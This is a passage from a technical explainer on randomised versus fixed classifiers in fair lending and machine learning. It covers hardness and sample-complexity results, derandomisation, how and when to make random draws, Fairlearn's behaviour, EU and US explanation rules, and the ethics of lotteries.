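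This example has an easy solution outside the list of ten models: accept everyone, as a majority vote of the models does. A majority vote is a reasonable fallback in other cases too, because its error in every population is at most twice the mixture's expected error. Whenever the vote is wrong about an applicant, at least half of the mixture's weight is on models that are also wrong about that applicant. A mixture with a worst expected error of 5% therefore gives a fixed rule with a worst error of at most 10%, with almost no extra work. Reducing the worst error from twice the mixture's to $\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon$ can be hard.

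### Balanced colourings

Larsen and colleagues prove this by connecting the learning problem to a puzzle called discrepancy minimisation. The puzzle starts with a square table of zeros and ones. The task is to colour each column blue or red so that, in every row, half the ones are in blue columns and half in red. Take this table:

| Row | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
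| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Colouring $x_1$ and $x_3$ blue and the other two red balances every row. But with only three columns and rows that pair $x_1$ with $x_2$, $x_2$ with $x_3$, and $x_1$ with $x_3$, no colouring works, because two columns must share a colour.

For large tables, the puzzle is hard even in a weakened form. A row's imbalance is the difference between the number of ones it has in columns of one colour and the number it has in columns of the other. Moses Charikar, Alantha Newman and Aleksandar Nikolov proved in 2011 that it is NP-hard to distinguish $n \times n$ tables that have a perfectly balanced colouring from those in which every colouring leaves some row with an imbalance of at least $c\sqrt n$, where $c$ is a fixed constant.

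Someone with an efficient learner for fixed classifiers could tell them apart as follows:

1. Treat each column as an input. A colouring is then a fixed rule that accepts the blue inputs and rejects the red ones.
2. Turn each row into two populations, both spread evenly over the inputs that have a one in that row. In the first population everyone repays, and in the second everyone defaults.
3. Run the learner on these $2n$ populations, with $\varepsilon$ below $c/(2\sqrt n)$.
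4. Calculate the returned classifier's error on each population. If the worst error is at most $1/2+\varepsilon$, answer that a balanced colouring exists, and otherwise that none does.

To see why the answer is right, take a row with $m$ ones and a rule that accepts a share $s$ of the corresponding inputs. The rule's error is $1-s$ where everyone repays and $s$ where everyone defaults. These add up to 1, so the larger of them is at least 1/2, and it equals 1/2 only if the rule accepts exactly half of the row. With an imbalance of $b$, the larger error is

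$$\frac12+\frac{b}{2m}.$$

If the table has a balanced colouring, the corresponding rule has an error of exactly 1/2 on every population. The proof uses inputs that the model family can label in every possible way, so the family contains this rule and OPT is 1/2. A learner that meets the fixed guarantee must then return a classifier with a worst error of at most $1/2+\varepsilon$. If the table is of the second kind, every fixed rule leaves some row with an imbalance of at least $c\sqrt n$. Since $m$ is at most $n$, the rule's worst error is at least $1/2 + c/(2\sqrt n)$, which is above $1/2+\varepsilon$.

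A randomised classifier would not help solve the puzzle. Accepting everyone with probability 1/2 gives an expected error of 1/2 on every population, whatever the table contains. In the three-column example, this classifier has a worst expected error of 1/2, while every fixed rule has a worst error of 1. The randomised guarantee is easy to meet here because the lender doesn't need to know anything about colourings.

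### What the theorem covers

The formal result assumes that BPP ≠ NP, where BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time, answering correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every input. The assumption is unproved, but most computer scientists believe it, since they expect randomness to add little to what efficient algorithms can do. The result applies to any model family of VC dimension $d$ for which one can quickly find $n=\min\{d,k,1/\varepsilon\}$ inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Linear rules are one such family. As $n$ grows, any learner that achieves the fixed guarantee with probability at least 2/3 must either take more than polynomial time to train or return a classifier that takes more than polynomial time to use.

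More data would not help, because the theorem holds even if the learner knows the populations exactly, as it would in the reduction, where each population is a row of the table and a label. The theorem also holds if ordinary training is easy, because the difficulty comes from satisfying all the populations at once. For any fixed weighting of the populations in the proof, the best model gives each input whichever label has more weight.

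The result concerns the worst case as $d$, $k$ and $1/\varepsilon$ all grow, so it doesn't show that the problem is hard for a lender with two groups. The proof also uses extreme populations. People with identical data always repay in one and always default in another, and the best achievable error is no better than that of a coin flip. Larsen and colleagues can lower that error by adding one input that is common in every population and always has the same label. If this input makes up 90% of each population, for example, the error of a balanced rule falls from 50% to 5%. The puzzle that fits into the learning problem also shrinks, to a size of at most about $(\mathrm{OPT}/\varepsilon)^2$, so the hardness weakens as OPT approaches zero.

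The proof also does not apply to a lender who knows which population each applicant comes from and is allowed to use that information. Such a lender can treat "$x_1$ in the first population" and "$x_1$ in the second" as different inputs and give them different decisions.

### When the populations agree about labels

The proof needs populations that disagree about the same input. Larsen and colleagues therefore consider populations that are "label-consistent", which means that people with the same data have the same chance of repaying whichever population they come from. The populations may still differ in how common each input is. Under this condition, an efficient algorithm can turn any randomised learner into one that returns a fixed classifier:

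1. Run the randomised learner to get a mixture whose worst expected error is at most $\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon/2$.
2. Draw fresh labelled examples from each population. Wherever the labels at an input lean clearly one way, permanently give that input its majority label.
3. For every other input, draw a model from the mixture independently and keep its answer for that input.

Because the populations agree, the majority label at an input is the best decision for all of them. The second step therefore can't make any population worse off than under the mixture. When populations conflict, a label that is right for one may be wrong for another.

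The third step is safe because the remaining inputs have little effect on the error. Let $\beta_x$ be the probability that someone with input $x$ repays, minus 1/2, and let $D_i(x)$ be the share of population $i$ with that input. Changing the decision at $x$ changes the error on population $i$ by $2\lvert\beta_x\rvert D_i(x)$. Larsen and colleagues call an input heavily biased if, for some population,

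$$\beta_x^2\,D_i(x) > \frac{\varepsilon^2}{8\ln(4k/\delta)},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. They show that the second step very probably finds every such input and labels it correctly. For the others, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that independent draws raise a given population's error by more than $\varepsilon/2$. That chance is at most $\delta/(4k)$, small enough to cover all $k$ populations together.

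What counts is thus a combination of how common an input is and how lopsided its labels are. With ten populations and both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at 0.05, these are the shares at which an input becomes heavily biased:

| Share of people with this input who repay | Share of a population needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.02% |
| 55% | 1.9% |
| 51% | 47% |

An atom that holds 40% of a population can be harmless if 51% of the people in it repay, because lending to all of them or to none produces nearly the same error. But the algorithm preserves only error rates, so large atoms remain a problem for a lender with a demographic parity constraint.

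The extra data needed is of order

$$\frac{k\,\ln^2\!\bigl(k/(\varepsilon\delta)\bigr)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

on top of what the randomised learner uses at accuracy $\varepsilon/2$. Apart from logarithmic factors, this is no more than the best randomised learners already need. The theorem assumes finitely many possible inputs, which Larsen and colleagues consider mild, since any computer stores its inputs in a finite number of bits. A separate stored decision for each input would still take too much space, so they use a hash function instead, at the price of one more logarithmic factor in the extra data.

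In the example with ten towns, the second step alone is enough. Every sampled applicant repays, so the algorithm fixes "accept" for all ten inputs and makes no errors.

### The cost of staying within the family

The fixed classifier that this algorithm returns usually isn't in the original model family. A lender allowed to use only approved scorecards, or only linear rules, would need a classifier from that family. Learning a fixed classifier within the family can require a lot of data, even with unlimited computing power.

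Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *Open Problem*, listed the amount of data that multi-distribution learning needs among the unsettled questions of the field. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, answered it for randomised and for fixed models. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the total number of examples across all populations is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{mixture of models from the family:}\quad & \frac{d+k}{\varepsilon^2}\\
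\text{one fixed model from the family:}\quad & \frac{dk}{\varepsilon^2}.
\end{aligned}$$

The second figure is the number of examples needed by the obvious method, which collects about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples from every population and chooses the model whose worst error on any population's sample is lowest. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that must return a single member of the family does fundamentally better. For $d = 100$ and $k = 50$, the fixed model needs about 33 times as much data as the mixture.

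The ratio describes how the requirements grow and doesn't predict what a particular project will need. The proof uses a specially constructed family, populations and loss function, and its lower bound has a very small constant, $1/240{,}000$. With the same $d$ and $k$ and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.005, the bound shows only that the learner needs more than about 800 examples.

The mixture's advantage also relies on the learner being able to choose which population to sample next as training goes on. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025) studies learners that can make this choice only in a limited number of rounds. Limiting label noise lets the data requirement for one population grow like $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$, but Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026) find in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* that $k$ populations still require on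 the order of $k/\varepsilon^2$ samples unless the developer learns each population separately.

Neither paper addresses the question that Larsen and colleagues left open. For populations that disagree about labels, there might still be a learner that needs only about $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ examples and ordinary training runs, and then combines the trained models into a fixed classifier using a slow computation. The hardness theorem rules out only fast ways of combining the models, and the data bound rules out only classifiers from the original family.

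### Groups within one population

A lender's groups, such as applicants under 30 or applicants from a certain region, often all come from one population. If an applicant's data determine group membership, people with the same data are in the same groups, so the groups can't have conflicting labels for the same data. Papers from 2026 show that fixed predictors do much better in this setting.

One of the problems is multicalibration, which requires predicted probabilities to match actual frequencies within every group. For example, if a model gives some people in a group a 30% chance of repaying, about 30% of them should repay. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) left open whether a fixed predictor could be learned from the smallest possible number of examples, which is of order $1/\varepsilon^3$. The best earlier methods for fixed predictors needed about $1/\varepsilon^6$. Two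 months later, Noarov and Roth (2026) showed in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* that an efficient algorithm can produce a fixed predictor from only about $1/\varepsilon^3$ examples.

Their example has two equally common inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, where everyone with $x_1$ defaults and everyone with $x_2$ repays. A randomised predictor estimates the probability of repayment. For $x_1$ it outputs 1/3 with probability 2/3 and otherwise 2/3, and for $x_2$ it outputs 2/3 with probability 2/3 and otherwise 1/3. It is perfectly calibrated, because a third of the people who receive the prediction 1/3 have input $x_2$ and repay, and likewise two thirds of those who receive 2/3. Fixing one of the two outputs for each input leaves an average calibration error of at least 1/6.

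Predicting 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$ would solve this case, which suggests estimating common inputs directly and rounding rare ones at random, much as in the label-consistent algorithm. But with only about $1/\varepsilon^3$ examples, neither method works for inputs with a probability between roughly $\varepsilon^3$ and $\varepsilon$. Rounding is safe only below that range, and direct estimates are accurate enough only above it. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the gap covers inputs that each make up between 0.1% and 10% of the population. A classifier avoids this gap because, unlike a calibrated predictor, it doesn't need the actual probability of each label. It only has to pick the more common label, and picking the wrong one adds little error when the two are almost equally common.

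Noarov and Roth solve this by computing a confidence interval for the repayment probability at each input, which is narrower for inputs that appear more often in the data. The randomised predictor may only output values near that interval. This leaves little randomness at common inputs, so the algorithm does little damage when it later fixes the random choices.

*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) covers yes-or-no decisions under a more demanding benchmark, where one predictor must do nearly as well in every group as the best model for that group. The algorithm needs about $(d_G+d_H)/\varepsilon^2$ examples, where $d_G$ and $d_H$ are the VC dimensions of the collection of groups and the model family. It can output a fixed predictor if a computer can sort the inputs, as it can with rows of numbers.

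The error margin in this guarantee depends on the group's size. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a group making up 5% of applicants could have an error up to 20 percentage points above that of its best model. The algorithm also needs a training program that searches over groups and models jointly. Okoroafor proves that, unless P = NP, one cannot in general build such a program efficiently from one program that searches over groups and another that searches over models. If each applicant belongs to a limited number of groups that the developer can list, ordinary model training is enough.

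Agreement about labels doesn't always make randomisation unnecessary. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, study a weaker requirement than multicalibration, in which predictions must match frequencies over the whole population but only be right on average within each group. When the number of groups is moderate, randomised predictors need about $1/\varepsilon^{5/2}$ examples and fixed ones about $1/\varepsilon^{8/3}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, fixed predictors need about twice as many examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

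The randomised predictor has an advantage when rounding scores to a short list of values. It can round a score of 0.63 to 0.7 with probability 0.3 and to 0.6 otherwise. The average stays at 0.63, so the rounding doesn't shift any group's average. A fixed predictor has to make up for its rounding errors in some other way, and Lu and colleagues prove that it needs more data in the worst case. Their randomised learner is also efficient, while a direct implementation of their fixed one can take exponential time.

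## Running a randomised classifier in practice

A lender that keeps its randomised classifier instead of converting it into a fixed rule has to decide when to make the random draw. The guarantees from training are averages over possible draws, so how closely the lender's actual decisions match them depends on how many independent draws it makes.

### When to draw

Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, everyone has an acceptance probability of 1/2, and the lender draws separately for each person. The gap between the groups' selection rates is zero on average, with a standard deviation of

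$$\sqrt{\frac{1/4}{1000}+\frac{1/4}{1000}} \approx 0.022,$$

or about 2.2 percentage points. The gap will exceed one point in about two cohorts out of three, and five points in about one out of 40. With 100 applicants per group the standard deviation is 7.1 points, and with 10,000 it is 0.7.

No mixture with independent draws has a larger standard deviation than this, because a decision varies most when the probability of acceptance is 1/2. For an even mixture of two models that disagree about only 10% of each group, the standard deviation with 1,000 applicants per group falls to 0.7 points.

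If the lender instead draws once between two models with gaps of +5 and −5 points, and uses the chosen model for everyone, the gap will be five points in one direction or the other. Drawing again every month would reduce the standard deviation of the average gap over a year from five points to about 1.4, but each month would still have a gap of five points.

The lender can also draw once for each person and keep the result:

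| When the lender draws | Gap with 1,000 people per group | Someone who reapplies with the same data |
|---|---|---|
| For every decision | Standard deviation of at most 2.2 points | May get a different answer |
| Once per person | Standard deviation of at most 2.2 points | Gets the same answer |
| Once for everyone | Five points every time | Gets the same answer |

A simple way to store a draw is to give each person a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and accept them whenever their acceptance probability $f(x)$ exceeds it. Someone who raises $f(x)$ by improving their finances can then never lose a loan they would have got before, as they could with fresh draws. The drawback is that someone with an unlucky number can be rejected repeatedly. If a person faces five separate decisions with an acceptance probability of 1/2 each, they are rejected all five times with probability 1/2 under a single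 stored number, compared with 1/32 under fresh draws. To limit this, the lender could let stored numbers expire after a year or two.

When the lender decides on a whole batch at once, it can remove the fluctuation by drawing exactly 500 winners from each group of 1,000. Everyone still has a chance of 1/2, and the gap is zero. This doesn't work for applications that arrive one at a time and need an answer the same day.

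A regulator who looks only at actual outcomes, and allows a gap of one point, would therefore find a breach in most cohorts of this size even if the acceptance probabilities were perfectly fair. It makes more sense to check the probabilities themselves, or to test whether the gap is larger than chance would explain. It may well be larger, because the classifier may fit its training data too closely, and more draws don't correct that. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FIFA*, trained networks on photographs of faces and found that the difference between training and test results was more than ten times as large for equalised odds as for classification error.

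### Trying again

A person with acceptance probability $f$ who can try $k$ times, with a fresh draw each time, succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

At $f = 1/2$, three independent tries give an applicant an 87.5% chance of being accepted at least once. In the earlier equalised-odds example, applicants with low scores had a one-in-fifteen chance of a loan on each try, which rises to about an even chance over ten tries.

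Cotter and colleagues make the same point about a randomised spam filter that correctly rejects an email 99% of the time. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one gets through is 63% for 100 copies and 95% for 300. A deterministic filter with the same error rate classifies every identical copy the same way, so resending a rejected email achieves nothing. Resending also achieves nothing against a mixture if all of its models reject the email.

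Repeat applications can also break a constraint. In the lending example with three kinds of applicant, the best randomised rule selected 50% of each group but used a random draw only for group $a$. If everyone who is rejected reapplies, up to three attempts in total, group $a$'s selection rate rises to 87.5% while group $b$'s stays at 50%.

Limits on reapplying slow this down but don't stop it. An applicant who can apply once every six months still gets three tries within a year. The limits also delay people with a good reason to reapply, such as a new job.

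Stored draws work better, but how well depends on what the lender attaches them to. If the lender hashes the application data to get the number, an applicant who asks for €5,001 instead of €5,000 gets a new number, so three slightly different applications give three tries. Cotter and colleagues note that a spammer could beat a hashed filter the same way, by sending messages that differ only in spacing. Giving similar inputs the same number offers some protection. If each cluster of similar messages has a 1% chance of getting through, 100 variants in one cluster have a 1% chance between them, but if they are spread over ten clusters, the chance that at least one gets through is nearly 10%.

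A lender can attach the number to the person instead, since it already has to verify identities. A small change to the application then helps only if it raises $f(x)$ above the stored number. That can still happen at the boundary of one of the models, but fixed classifiers have the same weakness. This works less well for an email provider, because a spammer can open a new account and get a new number for every attempt.

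### Storage, testing and debugging

Cotter and colleagues report that some practitioners object to randomised classifiers because they are hard to debug, test and visualise, and make a production system more complicated. Storage is probably the smallest problem. The mixtures in the paper's experiments had at most eight linear models, which take up almost no space, though eight large neural networks would take up a lot. Each decision requires running only the model that is drawn, but calculating an applicant's acceptance probability requires running every model in the mixture. The lender needs that probability to use a stored number $u$ and to give most explanations.

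Software tests usually check that a given input produces a given output, which doesn't work when the output varies. Estimating the variation from decisions alone is slow. A tester would need about 400 decisions on the same input to tell an acceptance probability of 0.50 from one of 0.55 with reasonable confidence. Testing the parts is easier. Each model in the mixture is deterministic, so ordinary tests apply to it. The tester can then calculate exact acceptance probabilities from the weights and check the random number generator separately.

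Debugging is harder when a fault shows up only under one of the models. If a customer reports an absurd rejection and an engineer enters the same data, the system may accept because it has picked a different model. To reproduce the decision, the engineer needs the data as they were at the time, the version and weight of every model, and the random number used to pick one. The generator's seed alone isn't enough, because the random number also depends on how many draws came before it.

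### How Fairlearn draws

Fairlearn, an open-source Python library, includes a version of Agarwal and colleagues' exponentiated gradient method. By default, the method runs for at most 50 rounds and, after each one, looks for the best mixture of the models trained so far. The `predict` function draws a model from the resulting mixture separately for each row of data, so calling it again with the same data may give different answers. The developers describe this behaviour as intended.

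The `random_state` setting controls the random numbers. It defaults to `None`, and passing an integer instead makes the output reproducible, which is convenient for tests but risky in a live system. Suppose a lender's website calls `predict` once for each applicant, always with the integer 42. The documentation doesn't cover this case, but the same integer should restart the generator at the same point, so the lender would unintentionally use the same random number for every applicant. If the lender sent applicants in batches, each person's number would depend on their row in the batch, and an employee could change the outcome by reordering the rows.

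Fairlearn also accepts a generator object in place of an integer. The lender could avoid the problem by creating one generator at the start and passing it to every call, because its state changes after each use. The lender would still have to log the results itself.

Another tool in the library, which follows Hardt and colleagues, adjusts the thresholds of a trained model. Fairlearn's *Threshold optimizer* demonstrates it on hospital records of people with diabetes, predicting readmission with equal true positive rates for women and men. The rule flags every woman with a score above 0.110 and flags those between 0.096 and 0.110 with probability 37%. For men, the band runs from 0.099 to 0.104 and the probability is 0.2%, so hardly any of their predictions depend on chance.

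Equalised odds across racial groups requires much more randomness. For Asian patients, the rule ignores the score 44.5% of the time and instead flags the patient with probability 51.1%. An Asian patient with the lowest possible score therefore has a 23% chance of being flagged, compared with about 5% for an African American patient. Fairlearn's developers warn that such a baseline chance is unacceptable in some applications. They add that using separate thresholds for each group might count as disparate treatment under US law or direct discrimination under EU law. A lender using a different fixed threshold for each group would face the same legal risk.

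### Showing that a draw was honest

The lender produces the random numbers itself, so it could keep drawing until a favoured applicant is accepted. Statistical tests would detect only crude cheating. If 1,000 applicants each have an acceptance probability of 1/2, the number accepted has a standard deviation of about 16. A lender that guarantees loans to ten friends adds about five acceptances on average, because half of the friends would have been accepted anyway.

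Standard cryptography offers a stronger check:

1. Before any applications arrive, the lender chooses a long secret key and publishes a fingerprint of it, from which nobody can work out the key.
2. For each applicant, it calculates the random number from the key and the applicant's identity number.
3. At the end of the month, it gives the key to an auditor, who compares it with the fingerprint and recalculates every draw.

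The lender can't switch keys after seeing who has applied, but it could try thousands of keys beforehand and pick one that suits a friend whose identity number it knows. To prevent this, the calculation can include a public random value that nobody knows until the lender has published the fingerprint, such as the result of a later national lottery. Using identity numbers instead of serial numbers stops the lender from refiling a losing application under a new number. But if the key changes each month, so does an applicant's draw, so a lender that wants draws to last has to store them.

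The auditor also has to rerun the models on the recorded data to check that the probabilities were right, since a lender could favour its friends without tampering with the draw by giving them an acceptance probability of 1.

### What a lender has to explain

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 22 allows such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the lender relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

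The leading ruling on that phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and that it had to let her understand which of her data the company had used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Where an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, the company must give the material to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

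In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that lenders could rely on the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision. A lender should check which wording is in force.

The EU's AI Act has its own right to an explanation. Under Article 86, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide one, and only to certain high-risk systems. National Law Review lists credit assessment as a high-risk use. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it would matter most to applicants rejected by a loan officer who relied on a score.

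In late 2026 the right in Article 86 exists on paper, but it depends on the high-risk category, whose rules don't yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules on which systems are high-risk, and what their operators must do, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit. The postponement doesn't cover Article 86, which is in a different chapter, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act became generally applicable. The amended Act also exempts private operators' high-risk systems that were in use before the postponed date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. An applicant rejected in late 2026 therefore probably has to rely on the GDPR.

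In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a lender that turns down an applicant to give the specific principal reasons, or to tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The lender can't just cite internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. The changes to Regulation B that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 concerned discrimination rules and special lending programmes, not the duty to give reasons.

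### Would "the draw went against you" be enough?

None of these rules mentions decisions by lot, and the Dun & Bradstreet case didn't involve one, so what follows is inference.

In the EU, a lender probably has to mention the random draw when it explains a decision to an applicant, because the draw is part of the procedure actually applied and the explanation may make no sense without it. Dun & Bradstreet gave a customer information that suggested very good credit standing, although the real assessment had led to her rejection. The Court held that the company had to explain how the actual result came about. An applicant who loses a draw and is told only about a good score is in much the same position.

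Telling applicants only that "the draw went against you" would probably fail too, because they would not learn which data gave them a 50% chance instead of a certain yes. A fuller answer might be: "Your income and payment history put you in a band where we accept half of applicants by lot. You were not drawn. With €4,000 more income, you would have been accepted without a draw."

Stored numbers make it easier to give the kind of explanation the Court suggested. Suppose the applicant's acceptance probability was 0.50 and their stored number was 0.62. The lender can calculate that another €3,000 of income would have raised the probability to 0.65, above the stored number, and changed the answer. If the lender draws a new number each time and keeps no record, it can only say how the income would have changed the probability, since even the same data could have produced a different answer.

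Under Regulation B, it isn't enough for a notice to say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, and a notice that mentions only the random draw seems too similar. If the draw picked a model that rejected the applicant for a short credit history, the lender can truthfully give that as a reason. But the other model would have accepted someone with the same history, so a notice that omits the draw might not describe the decision accurately. Giving both the short credit history and the draw as reasons seems safer.

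A rejection is hardest to explain when the mixture sometimes ignores the applicant's data, as Hardt and colleagues' solution for equalised odds did a third of the time. If the lender then rejects a person with an excellent score by chance, it has no shortcoming to name. The alternative with two thresholds has the same problem, because it rejects everyone a third of the time. A lender that must give reasons would do better with a mixture in which every model uses the applicant's data, even if it loses some accuracy.

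Checking the explanation is also difficult. In the Austrian case, an expert appointed by the national court wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's own. For a randomised classifier, such a list could include people with identical data and opposite answers. The list would make sense only alongside the record of draws, which the lender might have to show to a regulator or court rather than to the applicant.

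Appeals can also undo the constraint. If a human reviewer draws again, an applicant with a 50% chance of approval ends up with a 75% chance. If the reviewer decides on the merits, good borrowers who lost the draw will tend to win. In the lending example, half of group $a$ loses the draw. If a fifth of them appeal successfully, the group's selection rate rises from 50% to 60%. Group $b$'s rate stays at 50%, because all of its rejected applicants would default and have no good case to make.

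The lender could limit the review to correcting the data, recalculating the probability and comparing it with the same stored number. That would largely preserve the rates, but a reviewer who can never overturn a draw may not satisfy the right to human intervention under Article 22.

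## Whether it is fair to decide about people by chance

An applicant who is refused a loan by a random draw may object to the draw itself, however well the lender explains it. Someone with exactly the same data got the loan, and nothing either of them did explains the difference.

### Same data, different answers

This objection appeals to the principle that a decision-maker should treat similar people similarly. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) express this principle as a mathematical condition. Two people's acceptance probabilities may differ by no more than the distance between them, which measures how different they are. Wu and colleagues' metric fairness, described earlier, generalises this condition. Dwork and colleagues want the distance to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator might set it.

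The condition applies only to applicants' chances of acceptance. Two applicants with identical data are at distance 0, so they must have the same acceptance probability, but the lender may still accept one and reject the other. The lender's answer to the rejected applicant is that both had the same chance.

Fixed rules do worse by this standard because they have to switch from yes to no somewhere, often between near-identical people. Suppose the distance between two credit scores is their difference divided by 200, capped at 1. A threshold at 700 gives opposite decisions to applicants with scores of 699 and 701, whose distance is only 0.01. A lender can meet the condition by raising the acceptance probability steadily from 0 at a score of 600 to 1 at a score of 800. Those two applicants then have chances of 49.5% and 50.5%. Dwork and colleagues defined their classifiers as randomised for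 this reason, and they use a linear programme to find the most accurate one that meets the condition.

The "same chance" answer is incomplete, though, when the lender randomises to meet a group constraint. In the earlier lending example with three kinds of applicant, the best rule under demographic parity accepts each applicant in group $a$ with probability 1/2 and accepts everyone in group $b$ who has the same input, $x_1$. Yet 75% of the applicants in group $a$ would repay, compared with 50% of those in group $b$ with that input. A rejected member of group $a$ had the same chance as everyone else in that group, but can point to people in group $b$ who were less likely to repay and were accepted without a draw.

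Dwork and colleagues foresaw this conflict. They prove that their condition guarantees nearly equal selection rates only when the two groups are close under the chosen distance, meaning that members of one group can be paired with similar members of the other. When the groups are further apart, a lender that insists on equal rates has to give some similar people different chances. For this case they propose "fair affirmative action", which equalises the rates while treating similar people as similarly as possible.

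### Withholding a good prediction

Some methods randomise even though the lender can tell applicants apart. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) studies scores that are calibrated within each group, so a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of repaying. When groups repay at different rates, calibrated scores can't equalise both error rates across the groups unless they predict perfectly. The paper therefore equalises only one error rate, or one weighted sum of the two.

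Their method makes the score worse for the group that it serves better. Suppose that in group $b$ half the applicants score 0.9 and half score 0.1. Measure the false negative error by how far good borrowers' scores fall short of 1, on average. This comes to 0.18 in group $b$. In group $a$, where repayment is harder to predict, let it be 0.26. If the lender ignored the scores in group $b$ and gave everyone the group's average of 0.5, the error there would be 0.50. To reach 0.26, the lender does this to a random share of the group:

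$$\alpha = \frac{0.26-0.18}{0.50-0.18} = 0.25.$$

A quarter of group $b$ now has a score of 0.5, regardless of their records. The scores are still calibrated, because half of any random sample from the group would repay. But good borrowers who had scored 0.9 may lose a loan, and nothing changes for group $a$.

Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other calibrated score does better, as long as the lender can't improve its predictions for group $a$. Within a group, a calibrated score's false negative and false positive errors rise and fall together, so setting one determines the other. The researchers still call the method unsatisfactory, because it achieves equality by making one group worse off and puts that burden on people picked at random. The method also isn't always possible. On the COMPAS data, even withholding the scores of all white defendants would not have raised their false positive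 error to the level for Black defendants.

Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, object both to this method and to Hardt and colleagues' mixture for equalised odds. They argue that the methods waste information the lender already has. They also argue that the methods are unfair within the group, because people lose out through bad luck rather than because their cases are the most uncertain, and that neither group would choose them, since one group is worse off and the other gains nothing.

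Two of these complaints are about the constraint rather than the lottery. Using the band of credit scores from 680 to 800, which met the same equalised odds target without a lottery, also means ignoring what the lender knows, and it also reduces lending to group $a$ without helping group $b$. Similarly, in the lending example, the most accurate rule without a constraint accepts all of group $a$ and half of group $b$. Demographic parity halves group $a$'s acceptance rate and leaves group $b$'s unchanged. If the lender had a fixed number of loans to give, the loans that group $a$ lost could go to other people, but here nobody gets them.

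The complaint about unfairness within the group does concern chance. Whether a fixed rule is fairer depends on whom it rejects. A fixed rule using the band from 680 to 800 always rejects the applicants with the best scores, which is hard to defend to them.

Noriega-Campero and colleagues propose to equalise errors by collecting more information where prediction is difficult. In one version, the lender chooses how many features to collect for each group. In another, it keeps adding features for each person until the predicted probability passes an upper or lower threshold, or until further features stop helping. One of their four datasets covers 70,305 Mexican households, with 183 features for predicting which are poor. With the same average number of features per household, choosing the number by group gave both groups lower error rates than randomising did.

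This is a better solution when extra information exists and the lender can afford it. The experiments assumed that every feature cost the same, and left out the loss of privacy for people who have to disclose more. A lender that already holds every feature for every applicant can't collect more about one group and less about another. It could equalise errors only by ignoring some of what it knows about the group that is easier to predict, which raises the complaint about waste again.

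### When a lottery is fair

Philosophers have mostly discussed lotteries for things like kidneys and school places. Saunders (2008), in *The Equality of Lotteries*, defends them as a way to choose between people with equally strong claims to something scarce and indivisible. If two children have equal claims to one school place, ideally each would get half. Giving the place to neither would treat them equally but waste it. An equal chance is the next best thing to the equal share that each child ought to have.

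Saunders compares lotteries with selection and auctions. Selecting people by ability or need means ranking them by the strength of their claims, so it can't decide between equal claims. An auction favours the rich. A child could reasonably reject any procedure that gave other children with equal claims a better chance, but has no such reason to reject an equal lottery. George Sher, who also defended lotteries between equal claims in 1980, argued that they stop whoever is in charge from handing out the good as they please.

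Saunders was writing after a public outcry over a lottery for school places in Brighton and Hove, England. He thinks people were uneasy because they wanted every child to get the same education, which no method of allocating unequal schools can provide. One dispute about schools is weak evidence of how people would react to a random loan decision, but it suggests that equal chances won't satisfy everyone who loses.

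Exactly equal claims are rare, so the argument would seldom apply if it required them. The philosopher John Broome thought it did not. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) explain in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that Broome finds it implausible that someone should have an equal chance when claims are equal but no chance when theirs is slightly weaker. He proposes a weighted lottery, in which stronger claims get better chances but weaker ones still get some. If two patients need the same kidney and would survive with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, each should have a roughly even chance of getting it.

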